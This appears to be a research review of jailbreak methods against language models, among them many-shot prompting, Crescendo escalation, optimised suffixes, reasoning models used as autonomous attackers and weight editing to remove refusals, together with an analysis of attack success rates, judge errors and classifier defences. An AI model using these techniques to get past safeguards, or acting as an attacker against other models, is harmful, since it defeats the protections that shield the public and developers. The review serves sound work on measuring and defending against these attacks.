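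Anil and colleagues found similar power laws when models learned harmless tasks from examples, and larger models learned faster. This suggests that many-shot jailbreaking works through the same mechanism as ordinary in-context learning, which developers want to keep. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same kind of power law for the jailbreak in Llama 3.1 8B.

The examples do not have to contain the information the attacker wants. For requests involving deception, examples drawn only from discrimination failed, but a mixture from every category except deception worked as well as examples of deception. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested prompts of up to 128,000 tokens in *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?* They found that prompt length mattered most, and that repeated examples or even random filler text could get past safeguards. In-context learning can't easily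 explain the filler result, which may just reflect safety training being less reliable in very long prompts.

The basic attack needed a developer interface (API), because the chat products of the time did not let users insert invented assistant replies. The most effective defence that Anil and colleagues tried was adding a warning before and after the user's prompt, which cut the success rate of a 205-example attack from 61% to 2%. Adding examples of refusals only cut it to 54%. They had not yet measured how much the warning affected answers to harmless prompts.

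### Spreading the request over several turns

An attacker can also bypass restrictions over the course of a real conversation. In a method called Crescendo, the attacker starts with a harmless general question, then asks for slightly more in each message, referring back to what the model has just written. For example, a customer who wants the secret sauce recipe might ask about the region the sauce comes from, then its traditional ingredients, then how the chain's version differs, without ever asking for the recipe itself.

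Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, attribute Crescendo's success to models' tendency to follow patterns and give weight to recent text, especially text they wrote themselves. Xu and colleagues add that safety training consists mostly of short, single exchanges. Crescendo needs only ordinary chat access, and a filter that checks messages one at a time has little to detect because each message looks harmless.

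Russinovich and colleagues at Microsoft first ran the conversations by hand, with ten tasks and seven models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta. They allowed up to four attempts per task, and when a model refused a message they could usually edit it and try again. They succeeded in 69 of the 70 combinations, including two where a filter in Google's Gemini service blocked the output but the same model complied through an API without the filter. The tasks varied widely in severity, from instructions for making a weapon and an illegal drug to a rant full of swearing and a story about a knife fight, so the near-perfect score is weak evidence about serious harm.

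They then had a language model conduct the conversations. They report that, on a set of standard harmful requests, this automated version performed 29% to 61% better than other automated jailbreaks on GPT-4 and 49% to 71% better on Gemini Pro. The comparison included many-shot jailbreaking.

A related technique splits a request into parts that each look harmless and has the model put them together. Chen and colleagues trace the idea to conventional computer security, where attackers divide malicious code to get it past a scanner. If the user sends the parts in separate conversations, even a filter that reads whole conversations will miss the connection, so the developer has to rely on account monitoring.

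Defences built for single prompts transfer poorly to conversations. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined circuit breakers, a training method meant to disrupt a model's internal activity when it starts to produce harmful content. In earlier work, a range of unfamiliar single-turn attacks had an average success rate of 3.8% against models trained this way. The 2025 paper found that automated Crescendo conversations of up to ten turns could still bypass the defence. The automated scorer sometimes counted answers as successes when they did not meet the researchers' definition, so the researchers also carried out five of the attacks by hand to confirm the result.

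Xu and colleagues found the same gap with another multi-turn method, ActorBreaker. The activation detector reduced the success of 11 of their 13 attacks by at least 96% on both small models, but it reduced ActorBreaker's by only 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama. An obvious defense is to screen the whole conversation. According to SC Magazine's *Microsoft's AI Watchdog defends against new LLM jailbreak method*, Microsoft responded to Crescendo with a filter for multi-turn prompts and a separate model that checks inputs and outputs. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* notes that models which keep no conversation history resist Crescendo better, but few people would want a chat assistant that can't remember earlier messages.

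### Searching for a prompt automatically

People wrote the first jailbreaks by hand, but a program can try far more candidates. The simplest programs resend slightly altered versions of a request until one works. A more targeted approach came from Zou and colleagues in 2023, whose success rates on four commercial models appeared earlier in Schneier's account. They searched for a suffix s that, when added to a harmful request x, makes a compliant answer a as probable as possible:

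maximise log p(a | x, s)

The suffix can work even if it is meaningless to people, because every token in a prompt affects the probabilities of the answer and safety training cannot cover every string of tokens. The search uses gradients, which measure how the answer's probability changes with the input, so the attacker needs a model whose parameters they can read. To bypass a closed model, attackers have to find a suffix on an open one and hope it also works on the closed one.

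*Large Reasoning Models Are Autonomous Jailbreak Agents* (Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver, 2025) also points out that meaningless suffixes are easy to flag with a perplexity filter, which measures how improbable a prompt is as ordinary language. Other researchers have since produced suffixes that read like normal text, which makes this filter less useful.

Hagendorff and colleagues used reasoning models as the attackers instead. These models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which helps them plan a conversation. The researchers gave each of four reasoning models one harmful request at a time and told it to get a target model to answer. The attacker then held a ten-turn conversation with the target without human help. There were nine targets and 70 requests. Three models, two of which were also targets, scored the responses for harm from 0 to 5, where 5 meant detailed guidance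 that a layperson could follow.

The paper's headline success rate of 97.14% means that 68 of the 70 requests drew a top-scoring answer in at least one of the 36 pairings of attacker and target. *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2024, since updated) repeats the figure as an "overall success rate" without explaining this. The results for individual models are more informative. DeepSeek-V3 gave at least one attacker a top-scoring answer on 90% of the requests, GPT-4o on 61%, and Claude 4 Sonnet on 3%.

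The attackers' success rates varied just as much. DeepSeek-R1 obtained top-scoring answers from at least one target on 90% of the requests, and Qwen3-235B did so on 13%. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or stopped acting as the attacker and tried to prevent the jailbreak.

When the researchers made the requests directly, no target gave top-scoring answers to more than about 4% of them. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because each target received each request once in the direct test but in four ten-turn conversations in the main test. Still, extra attempts alone are unlikely to explain DeepSeek-V3's rise from 4% to 90%.

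The attacking models mostly used flattery, claims of an educational purpose and hypothetical scenarios. These largely matched the tactics in their instructions, so the experiment is better evidence that models can carry out known strategies than that they can invent new ones. Even so, the person running the attack needs much less skill. Hagendorff and colleagues want developers to train reasoning models to refuse this work. That would help with models accessed through a developer's service, but *Jailbreaking and Mitigation of Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* describes models with only a billion parameters that could jailbreak much larger ones after being trained to do so. An attacker can run a model that small privately, so the target model still needs safeguards that cover whole conversations.

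### Removing refusals from the weights

Someone who can change a model's parameters does not need a special prompt. Refusal training leaves much of the model's earlier knowledge and behaviour intact, so a few steps of fine-tuning on harmful examples can undo it, as Qi and colleagues showed. An attacker can also remove the refusal direction by editing the parameters directly, without fine-tuning, as Arditi and colleagues did.

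Fine-tuning requires either downloadable weights or a developer's fine-tuning service. A developer that runs such a service can inspect the training examples and limit how much training changes the first tokens of the model's answers. Once the weights are public, the main defence left is having filtered the pre-training data. Xu and colleagues did not test fine-tuning or attacks that supply the opening of an answer, so their success rates cannot be compared directly with rates for those methods.

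Models without refusals also make other attacks easier. Anil and colleagues used one to write the hundreds of harmful examples needed for a many-shot prompt, and noted that a publicly available model could also write them. An attacker targeting a closed model therefore may not have to write such a prompt by hand.

### What still works on recent models

Xu and colleagues tested 13 methods, whose average success rate was 59.2% against GPT-3.5 Turbo, 16.8% against o1-mini, 23.2% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 23.6% against Gemini 2.0 Flash. They attribute the newer models' lower rates to reasoning about safety rules before answering, more red-teaming and layered defences, although their tests could not separate these causes. They also checked whether the newer models had seen HarmBench in training, and concluded that this could not fully explain the gains.

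Multi-turn attacks and attacks that hide the request inside another task remained the most effective. ActorBreaker, a multi-turn attack, worked on 53% of attempts against o1-mini and 35.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. ReNeLLM, which rewords a request and places it in a task such as completing code, worked on 68.5% of attempts against o1-mini and 79.5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But it failed completely on Qwen2.5-Max, so developers can defend against it.

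Automated searches for a fixed string have largely stopped working on the better-defended models. One search guided by token probabilities worked in at least 91% of attempts against four older models, but in none against o1-mini, Qwen2.5-Max and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and in 5% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The success rate of variations on human-written templates fell from 92.5% against GPT-3.5 Turbo to 1% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet, though it was still 64% against Gemini 2.0 Flash.

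These methods are obsolete only against some developers' models. The same search succeeded in 95% of attempts against Qwen3-235B, one of the newest models in the study. Many-shot jailbreaking was not among the 13 methods, so its current effectiveness is harder to judge. In July 2026, Timm and colleagues tested much newer models and also found large differences between companies, but they used only static attacks, which don't adapt to the target's replies. Adaptive attacks tend to be more effective against well-defended models.

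### Why attackers combine techniques, and why wording expires

A deployed system has several safeguards, and a bypass that defeats one may have no effect on another. For example, a persona might get the language model to comply but leave the request plain enough for an input classifier to catch. An encoding might hide the request from the classifier without making the model more likely to answer. Combining the two gives a better chance of getting past both safeguards.

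Timm and colleagues built their jailbreaks this way from 67 techniques: 23 carry the harmful request, 21 strengthen it with additions such as a persona or examples of compliance, 17 change its form, and 6 are follow-up messages. The techniques can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers tried 1,000 random combinations and found 63 universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 and 18 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An experienced red-teamer then chose 500 combinations, of which 385 were universal for Grok and 231 for Gemini.

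Choosing the right techniques mattered more than combining many of them. Many of the random combinations included techniques that made no difference or lowered the success rate. The researchers allowed only one change of form per prompt, because a model often can't read text that has been through several. Anil and colleagues also found that the choice of technique mattered when they combined many-shot jailbreaking with other attacks. Asking for an agreeable opening made harmful answers more probable at every prompt length, but an optimised suffix helped much less once the prompt contained many examples. They suspected that the suffix worked only at a particular position.

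Developers can easily defend against a jailbreak's published wording by adding the text and close copies of it to a filter or to the model's training data. Russinovich and colleagues cite studies in which most publicly shared jailbreaks no longer worked. The underlying weakness is much harder to remove because it usually comes from something users want, such as role-play, long documents or a conversation that builds on earlier answers.

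Anil and colleagues changed the labels in their fake conversations, as an attacker might do to evade a filter. This affected the starting probability of a harmful answer but not how quickly additional examples raised it. Repairs can be limited to one subject. In biology, Timm and colleagues' expert-chosen combinations produced ten universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains they produced about as many as before or more.

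| Family | Weakness used | Access needed | Main defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reframing through persona, fiction or authority | Following instructions competes with refusing | Chat | Safety training on framed requests; detectors that read internal activations |
| Changing the form through encoding, language or document completion | Safety training covers fewer forms than the model can read | Chat | Wider safety training; several classifiers, including one on outputs |
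| Many examples of compliance | In-context learning; weaker safeguards in long prompts | Usually an API | Screening or modifying the prompt before the model reads it |
| Escalating over several turns or splitting the task | Reliance on recent text; safety training on mostly short exchanges | Chat | Screening whole conversations; account monitoring |
| Optimised suffixes | Unusual strings can make a compliant answer probable | Weights of the target or of a similar model | Perplexity filters and input classifiers |
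| Reasoning models as attackers | Mostly the same as reframing and escalation | Chat or API, plus an attacking model | Screening whole conversations; training models to refuse to attack others |
| Fine-tuning or editing the weights | Refusal training leaves the underlying knowledge in place | Weights or a fine-tuning service | Filtering pre-training data; controls on fine-tuning services |

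## How often do bypasses succeed, and how far can the figures be trusted?

Published attack success rates (ASRs) range from zero to nearly 100%, sometimes for the same attack on the same models. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tried eight attacks on three small open-weight models. One attack, which translates a harmful request into a language with little safety training data, worked in 96.0% of cases according to one judge and 2.7% according to another. Models differ in how well they resist jailbreaks, but readers can see those differences only after accounting for how each study counts attempts and judges answers.

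### What the rate counts

An ASR is a fraction, and studies put different things in the denominator. The per-attempt ASR is the share of all attempts that worked. The per-request ASR counts each harmful request once, however many attempts it received, so the researcher needs a rule for combining the attempts. The usual rule is that a request counts as a success if any attempt on it worked, which gives the ASR after N attempts:

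ASR after N attempts = (requests with at least one success in N attempts) / (all requests)

For example, suppose the customer who wants the restaurant chain's forty secret recipes asks for each one five times and gets a recipe in 20 of the 200 answers. Her per-attempt ASR is 10%. Her ASR after five attempts is 50% if the 20 successes came from 20 different recipes, but only 10% if they came from four recipes that the assistant revealed every time.

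Researchers use other denominators too. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026) divides the number of jailbroken conversations by the total number of conversations, while Xu and colleagues divide by the number of jailbreak prompts.

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, argue that comparing two attack success rates (ASRs) is meaningful only if both estimate comparable quantities and measure them accurately. They give the example of a study by Huang and colleagues, who jailbroke Llama 2 13B by varying its sampling settings, which control how the software picks each token. Huang and colleagues reported an ASR of 89% for this method and 31% for an optimised suffix. But they generated one response per request with the suffix and 392 with their own method (eight from each of 49 settings), then scored the most promising of the 392. If each response has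 a 1% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 392 succeeds is 98%. The two figures therefore can't show which method is more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on two Llama 2 models, taking 49 responses to each of 100 requests at every setting. The ASR for a single response stayed near 20% at almost all settings, but the ASR after 49 attempts rose with the temperature, which controls how often the software picks unlikely tokens. A higher temperature lowered the chance of success on many requests but raised it on others from almost zero to slightly above zero. Such changes hardly affect the average for a single response, but they make at least one success in 49 attempts much more likely on the requests that had almost no chance before.

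The number of attempts allowed can change which bypass method ranks higher. Nguyen and colleagues compared DeepInception, which sets the request inside nested fictional scenes, with a method that repeatedly rewrites the request. On the open model Vicuna 7B, rewriting succeeded on 64% of requests and DeepInception on 32%, but rewriting could generate up to 25 responses per request and DeepInception only one. When the researchers allowed each method five responses per request, DeepInception led by 50 percentage points. For this comparison they also cut rewriting from five separate searches to one, so the number of responses may not explain the whole change. The test used only 50 requests, so any single rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 14 points.

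### What repetition does

If every attempt on a request has the same chance p of success, and the attempts are independent, then all N of them fail with probability (1 − p)^N. Therefore:

P(at least one success in N attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^N

An attack with a 2% chance of success per attempt has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. This figure applies to a whole test set only if every request is equally easy. If half the requests have a 4% chance and the other half have none, the average is still 2%, but the attack success rate after 100 attempts is only about 49%.

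| Attempts per request | Every request has a 2% chance | Half have a 4% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 17% |
| 100 | 87% | 49% |
| 1,000 | Nearly 100% | 50% |

These two cases would be hard to tell apart in a test with ten attempts per request. To predict what a persistent attacker can achieve, researchers need to know the average chance of success and how that chance varies between requests.

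Repeating a harmful request can work without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B in their original wording. None of their three judges found a success with one response per request, but with 100 responses per request, a judge that scored the content of the responses found at least one success for 50% of the requests. The researchers used a temperature of 0.8, the default in Ollama, a program for running open models, rather than an unusual setting chosen to provoke failures. The result is consistent with training that makes refusals likely but not certain. However, some of the responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so part of the 50% may be judging error.

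Chouldechova and colleagues got an even higher ASR, 83%, by repeating plain requests to the same model, with 50 attempts at a temperature of 2.0. The 160 requests came from an earlier study by Chu and colleagues, which had reported 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods on this model and less than 60% for most of the others. The judges were not identical, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that much of the measured success of some elaborate jailbreaks comes from the number of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that anyone reporting the best of many attempts also report the success rate of plain repetition.

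The 83% is a weaker measure of danger than it seems, because many of those requests were harmless. The test counts every answer as a failure, even when the model should answer. One request was about how adult websites' subscription models work. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of ten requests on political activities. In the original study, Llama 2 7B answered 31% of the 160 requests the first time it was asked.

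Repeated attempts also have to differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that the differences can come only from randomness in the prompt, the target or its defences. If a researcher sends an identical prompt a hundred times to a model that always picks the most probable token, those attempts count as only one. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct responses to each request divided by the number of attempts.

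Keeping every response also allows fairer comparisons later. If a researcher has M responses to a request and k of them succeeded, the chance that a random selection of N contains at least one success is:

1 − C(M − k, N) / C(M, N)

Here C(M, N) is the number of ways to choose N responses from M. If four of 100 responses are successes, the chance that a selection of ten includes at least one of them is about 35%. Someone could use this formula to compare a method tested with 100 attempts to one tested with ten, provided that the attempts did not build on each other. Chouldechova and colleagues found that published studies often define their ASR ambiguously and leave the calculation out of their released code, which makes such corrections difficult.

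The number of attempts a test should allow depends on the attacker. A high attack success rate after 10,000 attempts is more alarming for a downloaded model, which anyone can prompt in private, than for a service whose developer monitors accounts.

### The power law for repeated attempts

Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, studied an attack that makes random changes to a request and tries again until one version works. Across many models, they found that the ASR after N attempts approximately followed a power law:

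−log(ASR) = a × N^(−b)

The left side is zero when the attack succeeds on every request and grows as the ASR falls. The constant a sets the starting level, and b sets how quickly the ASR rises with more attempts. For example, if a is 4 and b is 0.3, the ASR is about 13% after 10 attempts, 37% after 100, 60% after 1,000 and 78% after 10,000. If every request had the same chance of success, an ASR of 13% after 10 attempts would imply about 76% after 100. Under the power law, the ASR rises more slowly but keeps rising over many more attempts.

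This power law concerns the number of separate attempts, whereas the many-shot power law described earlier concerns the number of examples within one prompt. The most likely explanation is that requests differ in difficulty. If each attempt at a request succeeds with probability p, the chance that all N attempts fail is (1 − p)^N, which falls exponentially as N grows. The average over many requests can fall much more slowly, because the easy requests succeed early and those that remain increasingly have a very small p.

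The simplest case is one in which the chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The share of requests still unbroken is then:

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^N dp = 1 / (N + 1)

That is about 9% after 10 attempts and 1% after 100, so each tenfold increase in attempts leaves roughly a tenth as many requests unbroken. More generally, if the chances follow a beta distribution, whose density near zero is proportional to p^(b−1), the unbroken share (1 − ASR) is roughly proportional to N^(−b) when N is large. A smaller b means more requests have chances close to zero. Since −log(ASR) nearly equals 1 − ASR when the ASR is close to 1, −log(ASR) is also roughly proportional to N^(−b), which is the formula that Hughes and colleagues fitted.

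*Escaping Alignment* (2026) describes this averaging effect as well established and credits it to Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), among others. But the paper's own results did not follow a clean power law. It also disputes a report by Halder and colleagues that the power law becomes exponential when N is large, arguing that the change may only reflect the small number of requests in the test sets. This is plausible because any finite list has a hardest request, and once only that request and a few others remain, the rate at which the unbroken share falls depends only on their chances of being broken.

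Hughes and colleagues used their power law to forecast results from a tenth as many attempts. This could save much testing, but the forecast depends on the requests least likely to succeed, and a short test contains almost no successes on those. If some requests can never succeed, the ASR will level off below 100%, whereas the fitted formula always approaches 100%. GPT-4o's observed results departed slightly from the fitted line, with more success than it predicted. Hughes and colleagues suggested that reducing their classifier's false positives would allow a more accurate check of the law at large numbers of attempts.

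### Judges and their errors

Nguyen and colleagues scored their attacks with three judges. Keyword matching counts any response without one of a list of refusal phrases as a success. A fine-tuned classifier gives each response a risk score, which it learned from people's choices between pairs of answers. For the third judge, the researchers had the language model Qwen3-30B follow the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, an earlier benchmark. In the published instructions, r is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the judge rates from 1 to 5 how specific (s) and how convincing (c) the answer is:

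score = (1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

A refusal scores 0 and the best possible answer scores 1. Nguyen and colleagues counted scores above 0.5 as successes, so an answer with a 3 on both ratings narrowly fails. The table gives the ASR averaged over the three models.

| Attack | Keyword matching | Fine-tuned classifier | Qwen3 with StrongREJECT criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into languages with little safety training data | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
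| Nested fiction (DeepInception) | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive rewording | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Optimised suffix | 66.0% | 21.3% | 26.7% |
| Plain request | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Translation was the most successful of the eight attacks according to the first two judges and the least successful according to the third. The researchers read Vicuna's final responses to the translated requests and found that 31 of 50 only translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal.

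Keyword matching is a poor judge of that attack. The other two judges disagree in both directions, so neither is consistently stricter. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent human labels for the responses, so their results can't show which of the two is more accurate. The judges also used different methods to choose among several responses to the same request, which may explain some of the disagreement.

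With human labels, researchers can work out how judge error changes an ASR. Chouldechova and colleagues give the formula for a test with one response per request:

measured ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Here α is the true ASR. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of real jailbreaks the judge detects, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of failed attempts it wrongly counts as successes. The false-negative rate, 1 − TPR, is the share of real jailbreaks the judge misses.

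Chouldechova and colleagues use the formula to show how a judge can make two equally unsafe systems appear different. In their example, both systems have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each system's responses correctly. But the measured ASRs are 46% and 60%, because the judge has a TPR of 76% and an FPR of 16% on the first system, and a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 30% on the second. They also cite a real case in which two judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful answer, an error the judges rarely made with other models.

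FAR.AI's leaderboard includes an unusually detailed check of its judge. Timm and colleagues used a small OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, to score each response for compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content it contained. A response counted as a success only if it passed the thresholds for all three. Five members of FAR.AI's red team then labelled 600 responses by hand. Two people independently labelled each response in a fifth of the sample, and their agreement was 0.80 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means complete agreement.

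The automated judge agreed with the final human labels on 89.0% of the responses. It counted 2.3% of the failed attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. These figures may make the judge look slightly more accurate than it is, because the team rechecked only the 84 responses where the judge and the first human label disagreed. They changed 18 human labels to match the judge, which raised agreement from 86.0% to 89.0%. They did not recheck responses that both had misjudged in the same way.

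With these error rates, an attack that truly succeeds on 80% of requests would have a measured ASR of about 62%:

0.764 × 0.80 + 0.023 × 0.20 ≈ 0.62

An attack with a true ASR of 2% would measure about 4%:

0.764 × 0.02 + 0.023 × 0.98 ≈ 0.04

The judge's measured success rates are therefore too low for strong attacks and too high for very weak ones. For the very weak attacks, about three-fifths of the measured successes would be failed attempts misclassified as successes.

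Missed jailbreaks make universal ones much harder to detect, because a universal jailbreak has to succeed on at least 75% of a domain's requests. At the pooled error rates, a jailbreak needs a true attack success rate of about 98% to score 75%. In biology, the judge missed a third of the real jailbreaks and had no false positives, so even a jailbreak that worked on every request would be expected to score only about 67%. That can't hold for every jailbreak, since the same judge found ten universal ones in biology on Grok 4.3. The estimate also comes from only 60 responses. Still, finding no universal biology jailbreaks on Grok 4.5 is weaker evidence of safety than it first appears. Timm and colleagues acknowledge that their test may have missed some jailbreaks.

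The pooled rates may not hold for every model or domain. The judge missed similar shares of real jailbreaks on Gemini 3.1 Pro (24.7%) and Grok 4.3 (23.0%), but its miss rate varied more between domains, from 11.4% in cybersecurity to 33.3% in biology. False positives reached 7.6% in chemistry and stayed below 3% in the other domains.

The judge's false-negative rate is unknown for the better-defended models. The sample included 100 responses each from Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, but the final labels counted none of them as jailbreaks, so there were none for the judge to miss. The sample included no responses from Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, the models that did best in the July 2026 test. If jailbroken answers from these models look different from those by Grok or Gemini, the judge might miss them more often.

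Repeated attempts make false positives much more serious, as Nguyen and colleagues warn. If a judge with a false positive rate of 2.3% scores 100 harmless responses to the same request, and its errors are independent, the chance that it counts at least one as a jailbreak is 1 − 0.977^100, or about 90%. A judge accurate enough for single responses may therefore be nearly useless for deciding whether any of 100 attempts succeeded. Testers could have people check the apparent successes, which is much less work than labelling every response.

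### Single prompts and whole conversations

Many standard tests send one prompt and score one answer, though a real attacker can reply to a refusal. Conley and Chang (2026), in *Proprietary Problems*, tested 15 proprietary models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI with both single prompts and multi-turn conversations. They work at Cisco, which sells security products and so has a commercial interest in showing that models need extra protection. Each model received 2,006 single prompts. The multi-turn test used 6,986 attacks across all the models, in which the attacker could rephrase refused requests, adopt a persona or escalate gradually.

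The single-turn ASR ranged from 2.19% to 64.91%, and the multi-turn ASR from 7.89% to 88.30%. The table shows eight of the 15 models.

| Model | Single-turn ASR | Multi-turn ASR | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.19% | 11.16% | +8.97 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | +21.94 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | +55.25 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning off | 34.15% | 88.30% | +54.15 |
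| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning on | 23.98% | 43.47% | +19.49 |
| Amazon Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | −26.16 |
| Amazon Nova Lite | 63.61% | 28.87% | −34.74 |
| Amazon Nova Micro | 64.91% | 30.85% | −34.06 |

A low single-turn ASR doesn't guarantee a low multi-turn one. Gemini 3 Pro resisted single prompts better than Nova 2 Lite but did far worse in conversations. All three Nova models had lower ASRs in conversations than on single prompts, so conversations are not always harder to defend against. Conley and Chang don't establish why, but they built the single-turn set partly from prompts known to have high success rates, and the Nova models may have been weak against those.

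In Cisco's report, turning reasoning on lowered the multi-turn attack success rate of Grok 4.1 Fast from 88.30% to 43.47%, and the single-turn rate fell too. Both versions went through the same evaluation, which makes this one of the cleaner comparisons in the study, though it covers only one model family. Infosecurity Magazine reversed the result, writing that Grok became much more vulnerable when reasoning was on.

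The single-turn and multi-turn results are harder to compare. The single-turn ASR counts prompts, while the multi-turn ASR counts attacks, with an average of about 4.8 per conversation. Attacks in the same conversation are unlikely to be independent, so the multi-turn figures are less certain than the number of attacks suggests. The two tests also group their content differently. The single-turn results highlight hate speech, profanity and specialised advice, while the multi-turn results include murder, branded content and attempts to extract a system prompt. Some of the gap may therefore come from what the attackers asked for rather than the number of turns. Running the same requests both ways would separate the two effects.

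Judge error could also affect these figures. Conley and Chang used the success labels already attached to the data without rechecking them, and they report no error rates for those labels. False positives could account for much of a single-turn ASR as low as 2.19%, as the arithmetic for weak attacks shows. The largest differences, such as the 55-point rise for Gemini 3 Pro, would be harder to explain that way.

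In the multi-turn test, success rates varied much more between models than between attack strategies. Averaged over all the models, the success rates of the five main strategies ranged from 20.04% for Crescendo, which escalates gradually, to 29.89% for role-play. For any one strategy, the gap between the most and least vulnerable models was at least 79 percentage points. Breakdowns by topic are much less reliable, because most models faced only five attacks in each category. Conley and Chang tested the models without the system prompts and content filters that a finished product may add, so the rates may be lower in some products.

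### How much safety falls under attack

For the MLCommons benchmark, Goel and colleagues measured the resilience gap, the drop in safe responses under attack, on 39 open-weight models in October 2025. They started with 1,200 plain requests in 12 categories of harm, then applied every attack in their set to every request. They used the same judge for both rounds.

The average share of safe responses fell by about 20 percentage points, from 79.89% to 60.07%, and every model's score declined. The drop was between 15 and 26 points in 11 of the 12 categories. For sexual content it was 6.41 points, but models had answered only 59.28% of those requests safely to begin with.

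The benchmark also converts scores into five grades, mostly by comparing a model's rate of unsafe responses with that of a reference model. For instance, a rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference rate is graded "Good", and a rate at least three times the reference rate is graded "Poor". Under attack, 29 models dropped one grade, six dropped two, and none scored better than "Good".

The size of the gap depends heavily on which attacks go into the average. Two lowered scores a great deal, while the weakest had almost no effect. Since the benchmark weights all attacks equally, adding more weak ones would make every model look more resilient, even though an attacker would use the strong ones. Goel and colleagues say that the score does not measure risk, since an attacker needs to succeed only once.

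The judge's errors are a bigger problem. On 921 test items altered by the attacks, it passed 17.1% of harmful responses as safe and flagged 29.7% of safe responses as harmful. At the second rate, it would flag nearly 30% of responses even from a perfectly safe model, but it flagged only about 20% of responses to plain requests, so it must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of the safe responses there. If the judge wrongly flags more safe responses when there is an attack, part of the 20-point gap is judging error. Harmful responses that it missed could also have made the measured gap too small. Without separate error rates for plain and attacked requests, no one can correct the gap properly.

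Goel and colleagues considered this accuracy too low for a finished benchmark and withheld the names of the models. They argue that the judge is still consistent enough to grade models meaningfully. That is plausible for large differences between models if the judge makes similar errors on all of them, but the overall error rates they report can't show whether it does.

They planned version 1.0 for the first quarter of 2026, but in June 2026 MLCommons still listed version 0.5 as a draft release. Intelligibberish's *Why AI Safety Testing Can't Be Trusted* (2026), an unsigned web article, reports that in February MLCommons released a new testing method that starts from a classification of attacks. According to the article, the method responds to poor reproducibility between organisations and to judges that label the same response inconsistently.

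## How hard is it to bypass the best-defended models?

In July 2026, FAR.AI spent an average of $58 on queries for each universal jailbreak it found on Grok 4.5. The same attacks produced none on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has found universal jailbreaks in the systems it tested, including GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026. The results are compatible because FAR.AI used only static attacks, while a real attacker can adapt to a model's replies.

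### How classifiers guard a model

Anthropic began protecting Claude Opus 4 with a system called Constitutional Classifiers in May 2025, and OpenAI introduced layered defences with ChatGPT Agent two months later. Timm and colleagues think the strongest safeguards in their test came from more than a year of work on such systems. A classifier only has to recognise prohibited content, so its developer can retrain it without changing how the language model writes.

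*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), by Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic, describes thousands of hours of red-teaming aimed at finding universal jailbreaks. The paper's system has an input classifier and an output classifier, and its "constitution" is a written set of rules about which content is allowed.

A grader judged whether an attack had worked by comparing each answer with a list of topics that a full answer should cover. The answer had to cover a minimum number of them, and the grader also considered its technical depth and whether it gave concrete steps. This test is stricter than checking for a refusal, because a jailbreak that produces only vague answers would fail it. Timm and colleagues built their own lists for the FAR.AI test in the same way.

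A successor system, which Cunningham, Persic and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe, adds linear probes. A probe reads the language model's activations instead of its text. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results and converts the total to a score between 0 and 1:

score = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

Here h is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Suppose a model has only two activations, their weights are 2 and −1, and b is −1. Activations of 1.5 and 0.5 would give a score of 0.82, while activations of 0.2 and 0.4 would give 0.27. With a threshold of 0.5, the system would block the first response and allow the second. Probes need little extra computation because the language model has already computed the activations.

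The successor also uses exchange classifiers, which evaluate an answer together with the conversation that led to it. Suppose the customer who wants the secret sauce recipe persuades the restaurant's assistant to use a code name for every ingredient. A classifier that checks only the answer may miss the recipe, but one that also checks her request can match the code names to the ingredients.

Reading everything twice is expensive, so the system works in two stages. A cheap classifier checks every exchange and sends the suspicious ones to a more expensive classifier. If the first check costs c₁, the second costs c₂ and a share f of exchanges goes on to the second, then:

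average cost per exchange = c₁ + f × c₂

For example, if the first check uses 1 unit of compute, the second uses 50, and 1% of exchanges go on to the second, the average is 1.5 units per exchange, instead of 50 if the second checked every exchange. The weakness is that harmful exchanges the first classifier misses never reach the second. Developers can therefore make the first classifier oversensitive and rely on the second to clear most of its false alarms.

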